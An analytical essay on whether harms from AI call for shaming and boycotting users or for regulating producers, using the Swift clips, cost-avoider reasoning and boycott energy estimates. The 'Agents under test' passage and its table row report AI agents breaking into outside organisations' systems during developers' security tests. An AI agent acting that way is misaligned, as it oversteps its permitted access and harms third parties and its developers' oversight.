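# Individual consumer choice and upstream regulation as responses to harms from AI

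## The argument against blaming individual users

Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) object to its use of electricity and water, its effect on paid work, its training on other people's art and writing, and the false or harmful material it can produce. They disagree about whom to pressure. Some focus on the people who use it. They may organise a boycott, a refusal to buy or use something, with a stated target and usually a demand. They may also use shaming, which means publicly disapproving of named or identifiable people or organisations in order to change their conduct. Others want upstream regulation, meaning rules that bind those who design, build, finance or sell a product, before it reaches the user. People have had the same disagreement about litter, climate change and cheap clothing, and those now arguing about AI borrow many of their arguments from those debates.

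### The Taylor Swift case

In October 2025 Taylor Swift promoted her album *The Life of a Showgirl* with a treasure hunt. Fans searched for twelve orange doors in twelve cities and scanned a QR code at each to unlock a short video. Some of the videos looked AI-generated. Davies (2025), in *Taylor Swift accused of double standard for allegedly using AI*, describes a bartender whose finger blends into a napkin and gym weights that don't quite line up. PetaPixel's *Taylor Swift Accused of Using AI for ‘Life of a Showgirl’* (2025) lists a squirrel missing a limb and a treadmill display showing a warped "stop".

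Fans gathered under the hashtag #SwiftiesAgainstAI and called on Swift to address the matter and, if she had used AI, to apologise. They pointed out that she had long argued that artists should own their work and be paid fairly for it, that other people had used AI to make fake pornography of her, and that she was a billionaire who could have hired animators. Futurism also found fans who objected to the strain that AI puts on power grids and water supplies. Swift neither confirmed nor denied using AI, and the clips disappeared from her YouTube channel.

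The fans were right that at least one clip was made with AI. Google hides a watermark in what its AI tools produce, and Understanding AI's *AI ads are going mainstream* reports that the company's detector, SynthID, found the mark in the video called "Berlin". PetaPixel could not establish whether Swift's own team or an outside company had produced the videos, and the hunt was part of a promotional partnership with Google. Swift, her staff, perhaps a contractor, and Google might each have said no, but the blame fell on Swift, the most famous of them.

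People can also be blamed for using AI when they didn't. In October 2026, viewers accused the singer Olivia Rodrigo of using AI in the video for a remix of her song "Expectations", and she responded with behind-the-scenes footage (Stereogum, *Olivia Rodrigo Shuts Down Accusations About AI Video With “Expectations” BTS Footage*, 2026). Shaming users requires a reliable way to tell who used AI. Looking for odd details is unreliable, and it becomes less reliable as the tools improve.

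### Who is responsible

*How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) argues that moral criticism of individual AI use shifts responsibility away from corporations and governments. The three technology ethicists open with the Swift affair, though they wrongly describe the clips as a music video. They compare the fans to the people who called the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg a hypocrite for using plastic bottles.

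The argument starts from the premise that the harms are structural. With energy, for example, developers found that larger models, trained on more data with more computing, perform better. They therefore built larger models, which need more electricity and more data centres. No user made that decision. The resulting harm is collective, because many actors produce it together and no single user causes it or can stop it alone.

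Two ideas from economics explain why such harms persist even when almost everybody dislikes them. An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the buyer and seller and is missing from the price. If a data centre pushes up its neighbours' electricity bills, for example, the price of a chatbot subscription doesn't include the increase. A collective action problem arises when each person does better by carrying on, even though everyone would do better if everyone stopped. Suppose a million people each gain £1 from using a product once, and each use does £3 of damage, spread evenly over the same million people. Each user bears only three millionths of a pound of the damage from their own use, so they still gain by using the product. If everyone uses it, each person gains £1 and bears £3 in damage. Someone who abstains alone gives up the £1 and still bears almost all of the £3 in damage.

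Abstaining still does more good than harm overall in this example, because one abstainer loses £1 and spares the others £3 between them. But the abstainer bears the loss while other people get the benefit, and a remedy that depends on a million people making that sacrifice separately can easily fail. A charge of £3 per use, or a rule that makes the producer remove the damage, does not depend on such sacrifices.

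Maitra and colleagues' next premise is that companies design products that encourage the conduct users are then blamed for. A chatbot ends its reply by suggesting further questions, which encourages more use and so increases energy use. It answers in a confident tone, while small print tells the user to check important information. One study they cite found that AI assistants in 2025 misrepresented news content 45% of the time, which leaves users with a lot to check. Employers and software makers press people to adopt AI to be more productive, yet nearly half of American workers say they hide their use of it to avoid judgement. Companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, follow the same pattern. Character.ai reminds users that the AI is not a real person, and Replika warns that its AI is not equipped to give advice, but at the time of writing Replika had no effective check on users'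 ages.

On this view, reporting on AI's energy use has a similar slant. Published figures tend to give the electricity used for one query or one generated video, and researchers have even studied the energy cost of thanking a chatbot. Such figures make the harm look like a sum of small personal choices. They also fit some kinds of use badly. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, uses far more computing than one chatbot reply, and the person who set the task may not know how many steps it took.

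Maitra and colleagues also argue that moral blame takes up attention that political remedies need. This is usually called crowding out, where attention to measures aimed at individuals reduces support for measures aimed at the system. They borrow an illustration from the scholar Matej Cíbik, who contrasts two ways to frame the campaign against slavery. On his account, campaigning to abolish slavery, which appeals to the legislature, did more to bring about structural change than campaigning to free slaves, which appeals to the conscience of each owner. Maitra and colleagues then claim that the individual and systemic stories are often mutually exclusive, because public debate has limited room. This premise needs evidence more than any of their others, and a later section assesses the experiments on it.

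If the premises hold, companies and governments should be responsible for the remedies. The essay lists compensation or penalties for harm, recall or withdrawal of products, changes in how firms design and develop them, and new laws. For environmental harms, it adds proposals from the United Nations Environment Programme, including measurement of the damage, disclosure by companies, more efficient algorithms and cleaner data centres. According to the essay, teaching the public about AI will not be enough.

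They object to *expecting* restraint of individuals while firms and governments relax their own precautions. This thesis is narrower than "never blame the user" and easier to defend. They do not excuse individual misuse or deny that users bear some responsibility, and they say courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited cases that an AI had invented. Nor do they look down on people who refuse to use AI, and they speak well of the neo-Luddite movement as a basis for refusing together.

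The thesis also fits some of the essay's examples much better than others. Each user's electricity consumption is one contribution among a vast number, so the structural argument applies in full. A teenager harmed by a companion app is a victim rather than a contributor, and the reason not to blame them has little to do with collective action. A lawyer who files an invented citation harms one client directly, had a professional duty to check it, and could have done so in minutes. The essay's opening example, Swift, fits the thesis least. With a staff, a large budget and a business relationship with Google, she is much closer to the lawyer than to the teenager, and was in effect an advertiser choosing a supplier. The fans who wrote that she was too rich for this meant that she could have done otherwise, and the structural argument does not address that point.

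### Whether shame works

Anil Dash, a technologist and long-standing critic of the large technology companies, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Why shaming people about AI slop isn't enough to stop Big AI*, Dash (2026) does not object to shaming as unfair, and he wishes it worked better. ("Slop" is the common insult for careless AI output.) He grants that stigma against AI has taken firm hold among artists, designers and their fans, with programmers as the main exception, but argues that none of this slows the companies down.

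Dash's reason is that technology firms have already allowed for shame in their plans, or "already priced in" the criticism. He points to Facebook, where years of criticism have left many people half-embarrassed to admit that they still have an account. They keep it anyway, and the owners earn the same from an ashamed user as from a proud one. He also points to #DeleteUber, a campaign early in the first Trump administration that urged people to remove the taxi app from their phones. It briefly frightened the company's leaders, but they adapted, and most people forgot what the anger had been about. Dash concludes that shaming rarely stops people from using a product and just makes them quieter about it.

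Dash also complains that critics of AI offer nothing to move towards. The public hears of a choice between the biggest AI companies' products and no AI at all. For contrast, he describes the first campaign video of the New York politician Zohran Mamdani, who went to a part of the Bronx that had swung hard towards Trump and talked to people without scolding them. Mamdani asked why they had voted as they did, and then whether a rent freeze, free buses and affordable childcare would make their lives better. Critics of AI could ask its users in the same spirit whether they would prefer tools that their own communities own and control. Dash attributes their failure to do this to laziness and arrogance.

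The history of AI advertising since the Swift affair fits this account fairly well. The row over her clips soon died down, according to Understanding AI. Coca-Cola drew angry comments with an AI-made advertisement in 2024, then made another in 2025 and met a milder reaction. In a survey by the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, about 30% of digital video advertisements in 2025 involved generative AI, with 39% forecast for 2026. One reason companies use it is its low cost. An AI-made advertisement for the betting site Kalshi cost around $2,000. But these figures can't show what would have happened without the criticism. Swift's clips did come down, and BMW ran advertisements that contrasted its cars with AI fakery, which suggests that at least one large company thought it could profit from the stigma.

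Dash's examples also support only the claim that shame seldom ends a product, not his stronger claim that it cannot work for structural reasons. The people still on Facebook are those whom shame did not drive away, so their embarrassment doesn't show how many others left. And if Uber's leaders adapted to the criticisms, then a campaign aimed at users changed something at the company, even if it was less than the campaigners wanted.

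Both arguments advise looking past the user, but for different reasons. Maitra and colleagues mainly ask who *ought* to bear the burden, while Dash asks what will get results. A finding that shaming sharply cuts AI use would refute Dash's argument but leave most of theirs intact, since a tactic can work and still punish the wrong people. Conversely, someone who thinks users are fully to blame could accept everything Dash says and give up shaming as a waste of effort. The arguments do overlap, because Maitra and colleagues also call moral blame counterproductive, which is a claim about results and needs the same kind of evidence as Dash's.

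### The players and the rules

Both arguments rest on a distinction that the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein have worked out most fully. *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) separates policies by what they try to change. Individual-level ("i-frame") policies try to change what people choose within the existing system, while system-level ("s-frame") policies change the laws, prices, products or infrastructure within which people choose. Against obesity, a calorie label is an individual-level measure and a sugar tax is a system-level one. Against climate change, the pair might be a carbon calculator and a carbon price. *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, their later reply to critics, compares the two approaches to helping the players of a game play better and changing its rules.

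For AI, energy labels on chatbots and campaigns to shame people who use them are individual-level measures. A limit on how much electricity a data centre may draw from the grid is a system-level measure. Upstream regulation refers to system-level measures that set rules for producers.

The pair came to this view after designing individual-level measures for about two decades and finding the results disappointing. They cite an analysis by DellaVigna and Linos of every trial run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test small changes in how officials present a choice. Across 126 trials and 23 million people, the average effect was 1.4%, compared with 8.7% for the nudges reported in academic journals. Most of the gap arose because journals tend to publish successes. Letters and reminders of this kind differ greatly from public shaming, so the 1.4% figure does not apply to AI, but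 the gap is a reason to distrust impressive results from small published studies of behaviour change.

Defaults, the options people get by doing nothing, fall between individual and upstream measures. They can be very powerful. In a Swiss field trial, energy suppliers put customers on a more expensive green tariff unless they opted out, and over 85% of the individuals and 75% of the businesses stayed on it for years. But as Chater and Loewenstein point out, the change of tariff didn't lead to any new wind turbines. The suppliers assigned existing green electricity to the customers on the new default, and the overall energy mix stayed the same. So it matters who sets a default and whether it changes the underlying system. A law that keeps AI features off until the user asks for them is upstream regulation that works through a default, whereas advice to switch those features off leaves the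 system unchanged.

The distinction does not imply that system-level measures are always better. Chater and Loewenstein acknowledge that many fail and some backfire, and that individual-level and system-level measures can work together, as health warnings and tobacco taxes have done against smoking. Two of their commentators, Johnson and Dana, warned that a bad nudge wastes money, while a bad regulation can do damage on a much larger scale. Chater and Loewenstein agreed, and replied that the worst regulations are often those that powerful interests have written for themselves.

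### How industries promoted personal responsibility

People who object to blaming users often say that industry invented the habit. They tend to cite two stories, both accurate in their main facts, though some retellings go beyond the evidence.

The older example concerns litter. Keep America Beautiful, a campaign that began in the 1950s, ran a famous television advertisement in which an actor in Native American dress paddles a canoe through increasingly polluted water, comes ashore, and sees a passenger throw a paper bag from a passing car. It closed with the words "People start pollution. People can stop it." Makers of the packaging conceived and paid for the campaign, first the American Can Company and Owens-Illinois Glass, and later Coca-Cola and Dixie Cup. Chater and Loewenstein write that the food, drink and packaging industries spoke publicly of personal responsibility while lobbying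 against rules on their own products. Ten American states have barred their towns from banning plastic bags. After San Jose, California, banned them, the number of bags in storm drains fell by 89%.

The other story is about the oil company BP, which in the early 2000s began a large advertising campaign under the slogan "Beyond Petroleum" and promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint, the emissions that one person's way of life causes. Nearly 300,000 people completed BP's online footprint calculator in 2004. Chater and Loewenstein say only that BP promoted the term, which is a safer claim than the popular one that BP invented it. They rely on a 2021 book by the climate scientist Michael Mann, who interprets the campaign as a deliberate effort to make climate change look like a matter of private conduct. The advertisements and the calculator are facts, but the motive is an inference,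 though a reasonable one given how long the company and its allies had disputed climate science. These facts also don't establish how the campaign affected support for regulation.

Chater and Loewenstein explain the industry's motive using Mancur Olson's 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*. A rule on packaging would cost a few companies a great deal and benefit millions of people a little each. The companies therefore have strong reason to pay for lobbyists, while hardly anyone in the public has reason to spend a week working on the question. Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote the book *Nudge*, objected that this amounts to a conspiracy theory. Chater and Loewenstein answered that each firm can pursue its own interest in public relations and lobbying without secret coordination. Their answer seems right, but it establishes only that firms have the incentive, and whether they acted on it has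 to be checked in the record of each industry.

That record is still thin for AI. Maitra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling a Senate hearing that his company wants to give adult users freedom and "trust them to be responsible with the tool". They also cite the disclaimers and warnings already mentioned. These shift some of the burden to users, but they fall far short of decades of paid advertising. A larger difference is that the packaging firms taught the public to blame litterbugs, whereas the blame in the Swift affair came from fans who were hostile to AI companies and needed no prompting from them. The history gives grounds to think that AI firms may benefit when critics turn on users, but much less reason to think that the firms arranged it.

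### Which claims can be tested

Several of the claims above can be tested directly. The simplest to test is the claim about design, since a company could remove the follow-up suggestions from its chatbot for a random half of its users and compare how many messages each half sends. AI companies are well placed to run such trials but have little reason to publish the results, so a regulator might have to ask for them. To test crowding out, researchers can show some people a message about individual responsibility, show others nothing, and then ask both groups whether they support a tax or a rule.

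Testing Dash's claim that shamed users go quiet requires measuring both what people admit to and what they do. He is right if admitted use falls after a wave of criticism while usage logs stay flat, and wrong if both fall. A survey alone isn't enough to distinguish these outcomes, because people who hide their use from colleagues may also hide it from the interviewer. His point about alternatives could be tested with a trial in which all users face criticism but only some get a workable substitute. His claim that shame is "priced in" is harder to test. Taken literally, it is about business plans, which outsiders rarely see, and if few customers left, a firm that had planned for shame would look much the same to outsiders as one that hadn't.

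Who ought to carry the burden depends partly on what a person knew when they used the product, what else they could have done and how difficult or expensive that would have been, and whether anyone else could have prevented the harm more easily. These are factual questions, though no experiment can make the final judgement. For the Swift clips, the relevant facts would include who commissioned them and what part Google played, which neither Swift nor Google has disclosed. Swift has since called for "guardrails and gatekeeping" on AI, in late 2026 remarks quoted by Giella in *Taylor Swift Wants to Protect Her Music From AI*, though she was talking about what other people's AI might do to her songs.

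## How to find who can stop a harm

A critic who wants to reduce a harm from AI has to decide whom to put pressure on. Five questions help with that choice:

1. Does the harm fall on the user, on an identifiable third party, or on the public?
2. Can the user see the harm when choosing whether to use the product?
3. Does the user have a workable alternative?
4. Does the harm continue if the user abstains?
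5. Who could prevent the harm at the least cost?

The first question shows who has a complaint. Someone who harms only themselves may need help or a warning, but other people have little justification for shaming them. The next three questions test whether pressure on the user could be fair and effective. It can be both if the user sees the harm, has an alternative, and would end the harm by stopping. If any of these conditions fails, the pressure will probably achieve little or fall on someone who could hardly have done better. The fifth question compares the user with everyone else who might act.

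Users often fail the second test. When people agree to share personal data, they can't predict what a company's AI will infer from it, as Cofone argues in *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy*. A music service can build a personality profile from what someone plays. The data also reveals things about similar people, including some who never used the service. Other harms build up too slowly for the user to notice. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points out that each exchange with an AI assistant may look harmless while the developer can see a worrying pattern across them, and argues that the developer therefore has a duty to look. That duty is more limited when a design really protects privacy, but a developer evades it by choosing a design in order not to know.

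### The cheapest cost avoider

The fifth question comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who asked in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) how society should distribute those costs. Coleman (2005) explains in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* that Calabresi wanted to minimise the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them. On this view, an accident is worth preventing only if prevention costs less than the expected harm. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) concluded in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that for accidents and pollution, efficiency favours putting the costs on whoever "can most cheaply avoid them", a party lawyers call the cheapest cost avoider.

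Suppose a fault in an AI product will cost each of 10,000 users £50, or £500,000 in all. Each user could avoid the loss by spending £20 worth of time on checks, or £200,000 in all, while the developer could remove the fault for £60,000. If the users bear the losses, they will sensibly spend the £200,000. If the developer has to pay for the losses instead, it will spend £60,000 on the repair, and the users will be just as safe for less than a third of the cost. But if the repair cost £300,000, the users would be the cheapest cost avoiders.

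Often nobody knows these figures. In such cases, Calabresi and Melamed advise putting the cost of the harm on the party that can most easily bargain with the others. If another party could prevent the harm more cheaply, the first can pay it to do so.

Whether the cheapest avoider will respond to liability also matters. Logue argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that for physical injuries, the law should look for the cheapest avoider it can deter. Consumers misjudge risks in predictable ways, so making them pay for injuries won't make them careful enough, whereas a firm can calculate its expected liability and act on it.

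Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that Calabresi's test misleads courts in AI cases. The doctor, driver or loan officer closest to an injury looks like the person who could most easily have prevented it, but may have no control over the fault in the system. Segal would put liability on whoever can best observe and manage the risk at scale. Signs of such a party include control over the training data, the model's design and the monitoring. This seems more a warning against careless use of the test than a refutation of it, because a doctor who can't detect a fault can't easily avoid it.

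A deeper objection is that the test considers costs rather than wrongs. Calabresi asked what society should do about accidents in general, and Coleman thinks this displaced the older question of whether one person should compensate another for a particular harm. If a pupil's classmate uses AI to make fake sexual images of her, she might be the cheapest avoider, because she could have kept her photographs off the internet, but hardly anyone would conclude that she should bear the loss. Calabresi and Melamed themselves say that efficiency is only one ground for such decisions, alongside the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice. The test is a good way to find who can stop a harm, but it is less reliable for deciding who deserves blame.

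### Five cases

The table applies the questions to five harms.

| Case | Who bears the harm? | Can the user see it? | Workable alternative? | Continues if the user abstains? | Who could prevent it most cheaply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False AI-generated citations in a court filing | Client, opponent and court | Yes, by looking up each case | Yes | No | The lawyer who signs the filing |
| A teenager's dependence on a companion chatbot | Mainly the user | Poorly, because it grows slowly | Often not | Not for that teenager, but it does for others | The developer, with some help from parents |
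| Training on creative work without consent | Artists and writers | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes | The developer, before training |
| Electricity demand from data centres | The public, especially neighbours | No | For some tasks | Almost entirely | Data-centre operators and the developers they serve |
| AI agents that break into outside systems during a developer's tests | The organisations they enter | There is no user | There is no user | Yes | The developer running the test |

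False citations in court filings are the clearest case for holding the user responsible. A lawyer has duties to the client and the court that an ordinary chatbot user doesn't, and buying better software does not remove them. Even specialised legal research tools, which look up real documents before they answer, invent material at rates of 17% to 33%, according to research cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Some courts now require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

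Courts still have to decide which user to punish. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but fined only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the document at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

The answer is less clear for people who represent themselves, who have no professional licence to lose and may not know where to check a citation. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, find that both lawyers and self-represented people are filing more and more invented citations. If courts could run a reliable automatic check on every filing, they might become the party that can most easily prevent the harm when someone has no lawyer. Lawyers would still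 have a duty to check their citations, but courts would catch more of the damage early.

A teenager harmed by a companion chatbot would escape the harm by giving up the app, so the fourth question alone would point to the teenager. But dependence makes giving it up difficult, and a lonely fifteen-year-old may have nothing that feels like a substitute. The developer can see how long and how often each person talks to the chatbot, and can change the design for everyone at once. Parents can also act, but they see only their own child and may not see much of the conversation. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of people who role-play on Character.AI, participants disagreed about who was responsible for unpleasant exchanges. Some blamed the platform, some blamed the person who had created the character, and others blamed themselves.

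Someone who asks an AI model for an illustration usually can't tell whose pictures it was trained on. Refusing to use the model won't undo the training, although lost sales might discourage more of it. The developer chose which pictures to copy and could have left them out or asked for permission. An artist could keep all new work offline or send an objection to every developer, but the first would ruin many careers and the second would take a great deal of time.

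Calabresi and Melamed's paper also distinguishes two possible remedies. Under what they call a property rule, the developer would have to buy permission at a price the artist accepts. Under a liability rule, it could use the work without permission but would have to pay a price set by a court or another public body. Bargaining with millions of artists separately would be very expensive, which favours a liability rule. But a liability rule takes away the artist's right to refuse, which is what matters most to some artists.

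**Electricity.** An individual user can't see which data centre handles a request or how that affects anyone's electricity bill, and the data centre would keep running if that user stopped using AI. The operator chooses the site and negotiates the electricity supply. It isn't obvious whether the operator, the AI developer that rents the machines or the electricity company could reduce the harm most cheaply. But the operator has contracts with the other two, so Calabresi and Melamed's advice for uncertain cases suggests charging the operator for the harm and letting it bargain with them.

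**Agents under test.** In 2026 several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, reported that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during the developers' own security tests. No customer had asked the agents to do anything, so the questions about the user don't apply. The victims could perhaps have had better security, but relying on that would require every organisation on the internet to prepare for strangers' experiments, whereas each developer only has to isolate and watch its own. Customers could cancel their subscriptions in protest, but they can't prevent such a break-in by using the product more carefully.

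These answers broadly match expert opinion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks in a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. For nearly all the risks, the experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility of 4 or 5 out of 5, and they rated governments, regulators and standards bodies about as highly. They considered users and other affected people the most vulnerable but at most moderately responsible. They also gave comparatively low responsibility to the companies that supply computing power. This doesn't fit the electricity case well, but the rating covers many kinds of risk, and a data-centre operator can do much more about its electricity supply than about disinformation.

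The public is less inclined to name one party to deal with the risks. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports a survey in which 29.5% of participants wanted several parties to deal with the risks together, and 11.6% thought that users should address some of them.

The five questions can rank the parties, but they can't divide the blame into exact shares, such as 70% and 30%. People's judgements seem to have the same limit. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) compared how mock jurors divided fault with what a psychological theory of blame predicts. Where the theory predicted more blame for one party than another, jurors gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if they had handed out the same shares at random. Where it predicted equal blame, the shares jurors gave the two parties were within ten percentage points of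 each other only 37% of the time, against 27% at random.

### Products that people wish did not exist

The third and fourth questions can be difficult to answer because a user's alternatives depend on what other people do. A student can delete TikTok but may lose touch with friends who keep it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students.

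The economists ran the TikTok experiment in July 2023 and the Instagram one over the next two months. They asked students to value four weeks without the app in three situations. First, students said how much money they would need to deactivate their own account while everyone else kept using the app. Second, they said how much they would need if all the other participating students at their university had also been asked to deactivate for payment. Third, they said whether they would want to be paid, or would pay, to have all the participants deactivate, including themselves. The answers could have real consequences, because the researchers used a standard pricing method that rewards honest valuations and said they would carry out the mass deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university.

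The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit alone, and the average Instagram user wanted $47. These sums fell to $39 and $37 when the others had been asked to quit too. But the average TikTok user would pay $24, and the average Instagram user $6, to have everyone's accounts deactivated, including their own. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay something for this.

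The explanation is that a popular product can make life worse for people who don't use it. Let *u*(1, *X*) be what a person gets from using a product when a fraction *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) what the same person gets from not using it. Most earlier studies set *u*(0, *X*) at zero, on the assumption that a product has no effect on people who do without it. Bursztyn and colleagues allow it to be negative. If the price is *p*, and a world without the product counts as zero, there are two ways to measure its value:

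- The value of having access while others keep using it is *u*(1, *X*) − *p* − *u*(0, *X*).
- The value of the product's existence is *u*(1, *X*) − *p*.

A person is in a collective trap when the first value is positive and the second is negative. They lose by using the product but would lose more by being left out. For the average TikTok user, the first value was $55 and the second was −$24, which implies that *u*(0, *X*) was about −$79. That user would be roughly $79 worse off spending four weeks as the only one without TikTok than if nobody on campus had it for that time.

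The exact sums may be unreliable. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram one, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have disliked the apps more than other students do. Participants also thought the mass deactivation of Instagram had only about a 45% chance of happening. But those who thought it more likely put an even lower value on the app's existence, so doubt about the plan doesn't explain the result. A general dislike of technology companies doesn't seem to explain it either. When the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which do little to exclude people who lack them, students on average wanted the apps to exist.

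So a person who uses a product and also wants it banned isn't necessarily a hypocrite. The finding also shows why telling people to quit one at a time works badly in a trap. Each of them faces the $55 question about quitting alone, when they would much rather be asked about everyone quitting together. Among the students who wished the apps didn't exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out. In a later policy summary, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) recommend rules against design features that make non-users worse off. Such features let a company raise demand without improving the product. One example from the original paper is the green bubble that iPhones use for messages from Android phones, which shows that the sender doesn't have an iPhone.

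AI could create similar traps. A student might prefer that nobody used chatbots for essays, but use one anyway because the teacher will compare the essay with those of classmates who do. A companion chatbot fits the pattern less well, because the conversations are private and a user gains little from other people having them too. To find out whether an AI product is a trap, researchers could ask users the same two questions: how much money they would want in return for giving it up alone, and how much they would want, or would pay, for everyone to lose it.

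### Responsibility without blame

The user may still have obligations even if the answers to these questions point to someone else. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young worked out what those obligations might be, using cheap clothing as her example. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005), she describes a chain of importers, exporters, contractors and subcontractors between an American department store and the people who sew its clothes. The shopper did not set the wages or lock the factory doors, but Young thinks the shopper can't claim to have nothing to do with the process, because the shopper is part of it.

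Young separates two kinds of responsibility. The familiar kind, which she calls the liability model, looks for a person who voluntarily and knowingly caused a harm, and then blames or punishes them. She keeps this for people such as factory managers who break labour law. Her own "social connection model" covers everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process, and it differs from liability in five ways:

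- Finding one person guilty does not clear the others.
- It questions conditions that people normally accept, such as the pressure on every supplier to undercut its rivals.
- It looks mainly to the future, because the harm is still going on.
- Everyone who takes part shares the responsibility personally, though nobody can measure each person's part.
- People can meet it only by acting together, since one shopper's refusal to buy won't change a factory.

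Applying Young's view to AI would mean asking chatbot users to support a rule on data centres or join a campaign for artists' consent, without treating each use as an offence. Young also gives a practical reason not to blame people. Those who feel accused defend themselves and look for someone else to accuse, and when many people contribute to a harm, they can always find someone.

The philosophers Barry and Ferracioli, in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, object that Young's purely forward-looking view of responsibility lets people off too lightly, because those who do nothing today will owe no more tomorrow than if they had helped. They ask what Young would say in twenty years to the consumers and executives who had ignored her. If she excused their inaction, they would have had little incentive to act, and if she blamed them for it, she would have returned to something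 close to the liability model. They also deny that liability has to single out one culprit. If two people each light a fire big enough to burn down a house, and the fires join, both are liable, even though either fire alone would have destroyed it.

They are right that a contribution can count even when it makes no difference alone. But they also distinguish between liability to *blame* and liability to *bear a cost*, which removes much of the conflict with Young. A chatbot user could owe a share of the cost of cleaner electricity, perhaps through a higher subscription price, without deserving public shame. Their point about the slate applies most strongly to people with power and knowledge. An executive who has read ten years of warnings has a worse excuse than someone who first opened a chatbot last week. Young says that people with more power over a process have more responsibility for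 it, but she doesn't say how much past neglect should add to that responsibility.

Gunnemyr, in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, criticizes a different part of the theory, arguing that taking part in an unjust process is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of responsibility. The objection has some merit. A town councillor who has never used a chatbot may have a vote on a new data centre, and so may be able to do more about it than any one daily chatbot user.

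### Signs of a wrong diagnosis

Later events tend to reveal a wrong answer to any of the five questions. The clearest sign is that users do as critics ask and the harm continues. If thousands of people give up image generators and developers keep copying artists' work at the same rate, the answer to the fourth question was wrong. A second sign is that the people under pressure can't say what they should have done instead, which means they either could not see the harm or had no alternative. People in a trap may stay even though they agree with the critics.

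Another sign is that different people in the same position keep making the same mistake, however many are punished. The false citations look like an example. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to the legal software company Vaquill AI (2026). Penalties rose over the same period. heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* (2026) describes sanctions of more than $100,000 against one lawyer in Oregon.

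But these totals don't prove that courts were wrong to hold lawyers responsible. They include people without lawyers, and they don't show how many filings used AI without any errors. Judges and opponents have also learned to look for invented cases. A better test would be to track the error rate in lawyers' AI-assisted filings. If it falls after courts raise the penalties, they were right to hold lawyers responsible. If it falls only where courts or software companies check citations automatically, those courts or companies were better placed than lawyers to stop the harm.

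The opposite mistake is to regulate the producer when the remaining harm comes from the user. A sign of this mistake is that the harm continues even though products meet the new rules. For example, if a law required companies to reduce how often their legal research tools produce fake cases, lawyers might trust the tools more and check citations less. The number of false citations reaching the courts could then stay the same or even rise.

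## How to calculate what giving up AI would change

When one person stops using AI, the data centres run on almost exactly as before. A campaign hopes that many people will stop, so it needs to know what a whole group would save. The saving is the product of four numbers:

harm avoided = people who quit × use per person × harm per use × share of that use not replaced by other demand

The last number, the share not replaced, is easy to forget. If a thousand people cancel their accounts and the company gives the spare computing to other customers, the share is 0 and nothing is saved. If nobody takes up the spare computing, the share is 1. Leaving the number out has the same effect as setting it to 1, the value most favourable to a boycott.

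### Electricity for chatbots

A free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours (Wh) to answer a 100-word prompt, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI. A 10-watt light bulb uses the same amount in under four minutes. Someone who sends 20 such prompts a day uses 12 Wh a day, or about 4.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. If 100 million such people quit and no other demand replaced theirs, they would save about 440 million kWh, or 0.44 terawatt-hours (TWh), a year.

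AI-focused data centres used about 155 TWh in 2025, according to International Energy Agency estimates in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). If 100 million people gave up AI, they would save roughly 0.3% of that.

Each of these inputs is open to question. The figure of 0.6 Wh is at the high end for short prompts. In 2025, Google reported 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to Gemini, and Sam Altman gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query. Adolf (2026) still used both figures in late October, in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) suggests they are probably too high by now, because Google also reported a 33-fold fall in energy per prompt over one year. At 0.24 Wh, the saving drops to 0.18 TWh, or about 0.1%.

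Epoch AI's figure also includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. The company has already used that energy when a customer leaves, so quitting reduces development energy only if losing customers leads the company to develop less in future. Giving up long prompts would save more energy per prompt. Epoch AI earlier estimated that a prompt with 7,500 words of input uses 2.5 Wh and one with 75,000 words uses 40 Wh.

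The calculation uses a high estimate of how many prompts a boycott would prevent. If a hundred million people each stopped sending 20 prompts a day, they would remove two billion prompts a day, equivalent to most of the roughly 2.5 billion that ChatGPT received daily in mid-2025.

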